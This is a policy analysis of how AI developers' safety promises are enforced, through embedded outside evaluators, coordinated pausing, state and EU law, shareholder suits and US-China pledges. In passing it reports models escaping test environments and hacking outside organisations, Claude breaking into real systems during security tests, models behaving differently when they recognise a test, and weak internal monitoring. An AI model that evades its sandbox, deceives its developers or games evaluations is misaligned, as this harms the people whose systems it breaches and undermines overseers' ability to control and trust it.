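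Companies signed the accord voluntarily, and it has no sanctions for breaking it. An industry body could impose them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body in September that would test advanced models before release. Hassabis had proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. If companies had to belong to such a body to sell AI to large customers, the threat of expulsion could be a serious penalty. A body that only published test results would mainly raise p.

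### Pausing together

In *Coordinated Pausing*, published by GovAI in 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a more specific agreement. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would then study the danger, introduce safeguards and resume only when they had met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of this agreement.

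| Version | Why developers would pause | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | The public learns about failed tests, and companies care about its reaction |
| Contract | The developers have signed an agreement with one another | Courts would enforce the agreement, and competition law permits it |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all have agreed to pause if any model fails | The auditor is competent and independent, and has enough access |
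| Legal duty | The law requires testing and pausing | Regulators can judge the tests, and the law reaches all the important competitors |

Pausing together removes much of the competitive disadvantage of reporting a failed test, because the developer's rivals stop too. But it makes pauses more frequent. Suppose six developers each test four models a year, and each model has a 5% chance of failing. A developer that paused only for its own failures would expect 0.2 pauses a year, compared with 1.2 under a joint scheme, most of them because of other developers' models. A developer that had fallen behind might also welcome a failure that stopped the leader, so the tests would need to be hard to manipulate.

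Alaga and Schuett identify antitrust law as a particular obstacle. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and an agreement to delay new models could look like such a restriction, whatever its motive. A shared safety test is easier to defend than a shared limit on the speed of development. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of measures a company takes by itself, but a binding agreement among rivals to slow down would carry much more legal risk without an exemption or a law requiring it.

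A company could instead promise to adopt a measure once it had assurance that all the other leading developers would do the same, and explain what assurance it would accept. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' commitments, recommends this for measures that are burdensome and ineffective when only one company adopts them. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay if all its competitors have strong safety measures is similar, but Anthropic judges the evidence itself. A better version would specify the evidence in advance and let an outside body decide when the condition had been met. Competition authorities might still object to a company publicly inviting its rivals to restrict their output.

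## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In the September 2026 essay that called on companies to "pace the frontier", Dario Amodei also promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess its models and how it trains them. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

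By early December, Anthropic had given one team roughly the access it had promised, while OpenAI had agreed to shorter and narrower pilots. Neither company had given its evaluators the power to stop a release.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that the hack of Hugging Face in July arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model,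 and a test of the model cannot reveal these. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Evaluators need more than access, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said they also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

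### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Accenture's staff would try to make its models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

The two firms also do much other business together. Anthropic (2025) had announced nine months earlier that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, neither of which yet pays for this work. Accenture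 may do an honest job, but outsiders have good reason to discount a favourable report from a firm that would lose business if Claude's reputation suffered.

The second choice was METR, the non-profit that had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and talking to Hugging Face. The METR team's six members received company equipment and office space. According to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and the company cannot veto their analysis. Anthropic can, however, require METR to redact sensitive information.

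A month before these terms became public, Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which is worth a lot of money. Anthropic could also dismiss its evaluators at any time, unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisors.

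Some of these objections are stronger than others. METR does not seem to need Anthropic's support to survive, since its updates page lists about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its reviews have also been much harsher than one would expect from a captive evaluator. But the last objection is hard to answer, because the arrangement depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

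### OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

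Two of the evaluators published their terms in some detail, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Most tools and systems that Anthropic's own risk team uses | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and records of past runs |
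| Duration | Ongoing, under the September pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can redact non-public information | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | One report, which OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact and which cannot include results on internal-only models |

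OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers the cost of computing and approves the staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In return, Transluce may tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings, including results the public will not see, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

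Conversations with employees are more restricted. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so few employees will want to report a promise that OpenAI has broken. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

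Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

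In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall well short of what Altman pledged on 12 September. He calls the four evaluators credible and their investigations valuable, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. But OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company is retreating to a weaker promise, although he hopes the pilots will lead to something better.

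Both accounts of the programme can be true. The accord asks for an independent auditor or evaluator to assess a company's controls but does not require access like an employee's, so four pilots plausibly satisfy it. They do not satisfy Altman's pledge, and Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It is too early to call this a clear breach, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027. But if OpenAI keeps measuring itself against the accord, outsiders may gradually forget that OpenAI promised more.

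### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's review of 20 October shows what an outsider can add even with limited access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal version of the August report and conducted under terms that predated the new arrangement. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's checks.

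Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that, as a best guess, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's arguments that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that its safeguards would probably prevent harm from some other kinds of misalignment. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

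METR's reasons for agreeing make the agreement less reassuring. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do much damage, the case for safety will weaken as models become more capable, and Anthropic will have to rely more on the arguments METR found unconvincing.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report could not have discovered this, so the review raised p, the chance that outsiders would recognise a failure to keep a promise about monitoring.

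An earlier review followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report relied partly on a small staff survey whose questions METR thought were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so the review seems to have influenced the report, though perhaps not how Anthropic handled the model.

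The first assessments based on much greater access came on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is the clearest example so far of an embedded evaluator questioning a judgement that a company would otherwise have made alone.

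The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how far a company can limit such scrutiny without a veto. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the risk, saying that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how it speeds up research could intensify the race that worries METR. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see, and METR says that much of it could plausibly be read in more than one way.

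According to NPR, the report still raised concerns outside the company about how close the leading companies are to using AI to build more powerful AI without human help, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can also uncover problems before any evaluator sees them. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January.

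### Standards for independence

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter on what makes embedded evaluation credible. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets five conditions, which the 2026 arrangements meet to very different degrees.

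| What the letter asks for | How the arrangements compare |
|---|---|
| Independence: evaluators control their reports, do no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings | Accenture has a large commercial relationship with Anthropic, while Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI |
| Variety: companies bring in several organisations and let them publish their disagreements | Both companies have chosen several evaluators with different specialities |
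| Transparency: evaluators can speak freely to the board, and the company can redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons | Transluce can take its full findings to a board committee, but the public will not see results on internal-only models |
| Protection: companies do not sue evaluators or cut off their funding because of unwelcome findings | METR's outside funding helps, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly |
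| Access: evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see | METR comes close at Anthropic, but Transluce does not at OpenAI |

The third condition is the hardest to apply. The letter allows redactions that protect intellectual property, security or public safety, and Anthropic could defend most of its November redactions on those grounds. An evaluator needs somewhere to appeal when it thinks a company is interpreting those grounds too broadly. Transluce can take such a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. The committee is separate from the managers whose work is being assessed, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

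### Whether companies act on the findings

Even a fully independent evaluator achieves little if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 211 findings of possible safety hazards in particular models or companies' practices, 179 of which met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate response that the company had made public.

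The 86% figure may include warnings that companies acted on, because a response counted only if the company described a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and publicly credited the finding that led to it. A company that quietly fixed a flaw would score the same as one that did nothing. Some silence may be sensible, since announcing a fix can help attackers find similar flaws. But silence makes a company's promises less credible, because outsiders cannot tell whether it fixed the flaw.

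Governments were not much more responsive. In the study, 40 of the 211 findings had some influence on policy, and only one led to binding action. Nearly all of these reports came from evaluators outside the companies, so embedded evaluators may do better. They can raise a problem while engineers are still working on the model and check later whether anyone fixed it. METR has found new weaknesses in both companies' internal monitoring during exercises that lasted only three weeks.

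### Evaluators compared with a garrison

Embedded evaluators resemble a small garrison in some respects. Six evaluators cannot stop a company from releasing a model, just as a few thousand soldiers could not have stopped the Red Army. The evaluators' presence is supposed to make a breach harder to hide and to raise the penalty for it, k. They raise p by reporting what they see, and could raise k by leaving in public protest.

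Suppose a company would gain 30 by releasing a model without the safeguards it promised, and would lose 40 if outsiders recognised the breach. Its evaluators notice a breach 90% of the time. If they can publish their evidence, outsiders believe them 90% of the time, so p, the probability that outsiders recognise a breach, is 0.81. The expected penalty is 32.4, which is more than the gain, so the company keeps its promise. If the company can redact the evidence, and outsiders then believe the evaluators only 60% of the time, p falls to 0.54 and the expected penalty to 21.6. The company now breaks its promise, even though its evaluators are as likely to notice a breach as before.

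A protest resignation that raised the penalty from 40 to 60 would bring the expected penalty back to 32.4. But evaluators can resign only once, and afterwards nobody is left inside to watch. They may also be unable to explain their reasons without revealing confidential information. Short contracts weaken the threat further, because when a six-week pilot ends without being renewed, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the two sides fell out or the work was finished.

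The response may come too late, as it may after a quick conquest. A company can finish training a model, or even release it, before anyone reads the evaluators' report. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's July models in November, almost four months later. Transluce cannot publish anything about a model that OpenAI uses only internally, although Apollo thinks some of the worst risks may arise during internal use.

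The comparison between outside evaluators and the American garrison in Berlin fails in two important ways. The company that might break its promise hosts the evaluators and can make them leave, whereas the Soviet Union could not order the garrison out. Also, an attack on the garrison would have drawn in a government with a powerful army, but evaluators have no comparable force behind them.

Better contracts could supply some of what is missing:

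- **A hold on release.** The company could agree not to release a model, or start its next large training run, until the evaluators have reported and a board committee has answered them in writing.
- **A duty to respond.** It could promise to publish a specific response to each serious finding within, say, 60 days. Anyone could then check whether it had done so.
- **Protection from removal.** A contract could last several years, with payment in advance into a fund the company does not control. The company could end it early only with the consent of a neutral body, and departing evaluators could publish their reasons.
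- **An outside judge of redactions.** A person with the necessary clearance, whom neither side employs, could decide quickly whether a redaction was justified.

A hold on release would help the most, because it is the only one of these terms that stops a company from releasing a model before the report. But someone would have to be willing to enforce it. An evaluator that hopes for another contract might agree to waive the hold, like the third person in Schelling's bet. Such a deal would be harder to arrange if several evaluators had the right to insist on the hold.

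A permanent veto would go further, but it has serious drawbacks. Evaluators can misread ambiguous evidence, and they do not answer to the people who would lose a useful product. Employees might speak less openly to someone who could cancel their project, and companies would have more reason to choose lenient evaluators. Letting evaluators delay a decision for a few weeks would reduce these problems. That power could have mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI alone decided when to restart its largest training run.

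## Laws that hold companies to their own safety frameworks

Evaluators can work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only while the companies allow it, but a law applies whether or not they consent. Since January 2026 California has required the largest AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and New York will do so from January 2027. Both states let each company decide what it promises and change the promise later. The European Union, which began enforcing its rules for advanced models in August 2026, goes further.

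### What California's law requires

The main duties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) apply to "large frontier developers" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks from models it uses only internally. The framework must address catastrophic risks, which the law defines as foreseeable and material risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. But the law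 sets no capability threshold of its own and requires no particular safeguard.

SB 53 creates legal exposure by requiring companies to "comply with" their own frameworks. When Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late, it had broken only its own policy. A similar lapse under a framework covered by the law could now lead to a fine.

A company would also find it harder to hide a lapse. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that skips a promised test must therefore admit it, leave a visible gap in its report, or lie and risk a second violation.

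SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not stop them from telling the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger, or punish them for doing so. It must give them an anonymous internal channel for raising these concerns and report back every month on what it has done. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

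Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer outside the risk team who notices a broken promise must rely on California's general whistleblower law, and the new protections do not cover talking to journalists. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that the amendments removed contractors, added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

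Only the Attorney General can sue for that penalty, so nobody can collect it if the Attorney General chooses not to sue. The bet in Schelling's example has the same weakness. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

### New York and the European Union

In March 2026, New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to bring it closer to California's law, and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

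| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| What the company must follow | Its own framework | Its own framework, which must be detailed | A legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Effect of rewriting the framework | The new version replaces the old promise | The same, but a regulator can add rules | The legal duty remains |
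| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Power to withdraw an unsafe model | None in the statute | None in the statute | Yes |

The most useful difference between the state laws may be their wording. California asks a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, whereas New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules to implement the law, a power that California's responsible agency largely lacks, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The department could use this power to reject frameworks that are too vague to test.

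Illinois passed a third law of this kind in July 2026 and became the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits begin in January 2028. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that auditors must have no financial conflicts of interest and companies must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report.

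The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks such as loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks. A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, which includes writing a safety framework and giving it to the European Commission's AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the legal duty.

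The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, or restrict or recall the model, but the European Commission says it prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues." These may solve a problem quickly, but customers and employees learn little from them.

### The fine and the publicity

Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year in February 2026, or about $1.6 million an hour. At that rate, less than 40 minutes of revenue would cover the maximum California fine for one violation.

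Suppose a company could gain $400 million by releasing a leading model a month early, without the outside testing it had promised. A $1 million fine would hardly affect the decision, even if the company were certain to pay it. To deter the company through fines alone, the Attorney General would have to be sure of proving more than 400 violations at $1 million each, and SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If each day or each user counted separately, the total fine could be far more than $1 million.

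For a company with $14 billion in turnover, the maximum European fine would be $420 million. That exceeds g, the gain from breaking the promise, if the company is certain to pay, but a 50% chance of paying reduces the expected penalty to $210 million. The maximum European fine rises with turnover, while California's stays the same even as g rises with the value of each new model.

SB 53 can still change the company's decision by making a breach easier to recognise. Suppose a breach would cost the company $600 million if customers, staff and business partners learned of it. Without the law, there is a 20% chance that they will, so the expected penalty is $120 million and the company breaks its promise. If compulsory reports and whistleblower protections raise the chance to 70%, the expected penalty rises to $420.7 million, of which the fine contributes only $0.7 million, and the company keeps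 its promise.

This works only if somebody is willing to impose the larger penalty. If the reaction of customers and staff would cost the company only $100 million, the total penalty would be $101 million even if a violation were certain to be detected. A court ruling might make them react more strongly, because it would settle whether the company had broken its promise. But they wouldn't see some of the best evidence, because under the law companies send their incident reports and their assessments of internal models to the state confidentially.

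### Rewriting the promise first

Under SB 53, a company can escape a promise by changing its framework before it acts. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change, but no official can reject the justification. The wording even seems to let a company change a rule, release a model the next day and publish the change weeks later, although the report it must publish at release would make this hard to hide. In the breach condition, the law raises p × k but has little effect on r, the penalty for openly withdrawing a promise.

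A company can also keep its boldest promises out of the framework that the law covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. That policy's promise to pause, which Anthropic withdrew two months later, may therefore never have been legally enforceable, though the law's ban on misleading statements could still apply to what the company said about it.

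Punishing broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. One developer might write that an outside laboratory will test every major model for four weeks, and another that it will use outside testing "where appropriate". Both would have described their approach, as California requires. The first would break the law if the testing lasted only three weeks, while the second could probably cancel it without penalty.

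Revisions to safety frameworks since 2025 do not show a clear move from specific rules to general standards. Anthropic began making that change in October 2024, three months before a legislator introduced SB 53, and it supported the bill. Google DeepMind's framework has become more detailed. Nobody can isolate the law's effect, because there are so few companies and they have so many other reasons to revise their policies.

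A dispute over one OpenAI release is more direct evidence that loose wording helps a company. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The group said this rating required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model itself, and it found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

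OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report for the new model, OpenAI had clarified that the requirement applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to act alone over long periods. OpenAI may have meant this all along, but it explained the rule in the same report where it described how it had applied it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release.

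The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that SB 53 requires little of a company, which may choose and change its own plan as long as it is honest and follows the current version. The Attorney General's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing state law. No lawsuit over the release appears to have followed, so the allegation remains unproven.

Supporters of the law reply that public, justified changes are valuable in themselves. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, argues that governments could lock in bad rules by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that later laws can use. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed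 rules can.

The case for letting companies revise their frameworks is strong when a revision corrects a mistake. For example, a law that froze Anthropic's original three-month testing schedule would have made safety worse. Published versions also let critics see exactly which words a company removed. But if a company explains a change only when it releases a model, or afterward, employees and customers have no time to object. A state could require a 60-day wait before any change that weakens a safeguard takes effect, and exempt changes that strengthen one. Companies would keep most of their flexibility and could still withdraw a promise, but not just before a release.

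### Enforcement after the 2026 hacks

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California's SB 53 did not cover the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, and the law's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, called the omission a mistake. Most kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The other kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into several companies without hurting anyone can fall outside all of these categories.

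New York uses the same definition. Its companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, but the shorter deadline won't help with events that fall outside the definition.

Other officials used more general powers. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its isolated testing environment really was isolated. Neither Pennsylvania nor Iowa had a law like SB 53.

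The European AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October a senior commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a news report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

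On 5 December, Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a Chinese news report citing unnamed sources, said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month. If it does, the case will test whether the Commission can in practice impose the largest fines and recall a model.

### Customers and shareholders

A company that misdescribes its safety work may also break older laws. American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has long used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy settlement with the commission. The commission could treat broken safety promises the same way if the promises were specific and mattered to customers.

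Florida took a broader approach in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT on claims including deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the surrender of profits. At that rate, the court would have to find 40,000 violations to match the $400 million gain in the earlier example, which is conceivable for a product with so many users. But the allegations concern harm to the public from ChatGPT, so a win for Florida would not necessarily make a promise about catastrophic risk enforceable.

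Securities law became more important for Anthropic when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the documents registering an offering contained a materially false or misleading statement, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If a false safety claim in those documents came to light and left the shares worth 10% less than the offer price, buyers could claim about $8.1 billion on an $81.3 billion offering. That is more than 8,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

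The company could reduce that sum by proving that something else had caused the fall. Buyers must also show that the statement was false or misleading when Anthropic made it. A sincere plan to be careful does not become false because the company later changes its mind. Courts tend to dismiss general assurances as too vague for investors to rely on, and they might well dismiss Amodei's statement to investors that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" for that reason. For statements outside the offering documents, shareholders usually have to prove intent or recklessness under the general fraud rules.

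To win damages, shareholders must also show that they lost money. If a company releases a profitable model without the safeguards it promised, its share price may rise, leaving investors with no loss to recover even if the public is in greater danger. Securities law therefore gives Anthropic a strong reason to describe its present safeguards accurately, but a much weaker reason to keep promising them.

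### Replacing self-set promises

If governments set safety requirements themselves, companies could not remove them by editing their own policies. In November 2026 California published recommendations for doing this, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and release, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. But these are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to act on them.

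Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy, but it does not set in advance what a model has to pass. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model, and would be fined at least $1 million a day for releasing it anyway. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

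Federal action could also weaken the existing laws. President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and in his policy framework he asks Congress to override state rules on AI development. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the California and New York laws to be prime targets. If Congress overrode them without setting its own requirements, American companies' frameworks would again be voluntary in the United States, though the European duties would still apply to models they offered in Europe.

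## American and Chinese pledges on AI

A government can fine an AI company that breaks a legal commitment, or take its model off the market. No court or regulator has that power over the American and Chinese governments, so their pledges to each other depend on what each would lose by breaking them. Between November 2024 and November 2026, the two governments made several brief pledges about AI, only one of which included a date that outsiders could check.

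### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. President Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for such talks six months earlier, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the Americans sent technical experts, that the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and that the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see "a trap" in American proposals to limit a capability. Their suspicion is understandable, since a limit agreed while one side is ahead can preserve that side's lead.

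In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers only the decision to fire, so either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles, choose targets or advise the person who decides. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes the accord more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which would rule out many of those uses too. The United States had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" in its 2022 nuclear policy review, so the pledge required little new from it.

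The governments did not formally discuss AI risk again until Trump visited China in May 2026, according to *China US launch AI dialogue*. Xi's state visit to Washington that September produced two more pledges. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House wording, which is nearly identical but uses Trump's term "super intelligence" and puts the next exchange "by" November instead of "in" November.

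Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either government quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had publicly explained who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning. Suppose an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials might have only hours to decide whether this was an accident or an attack, and an American warning would help only if they believed it.

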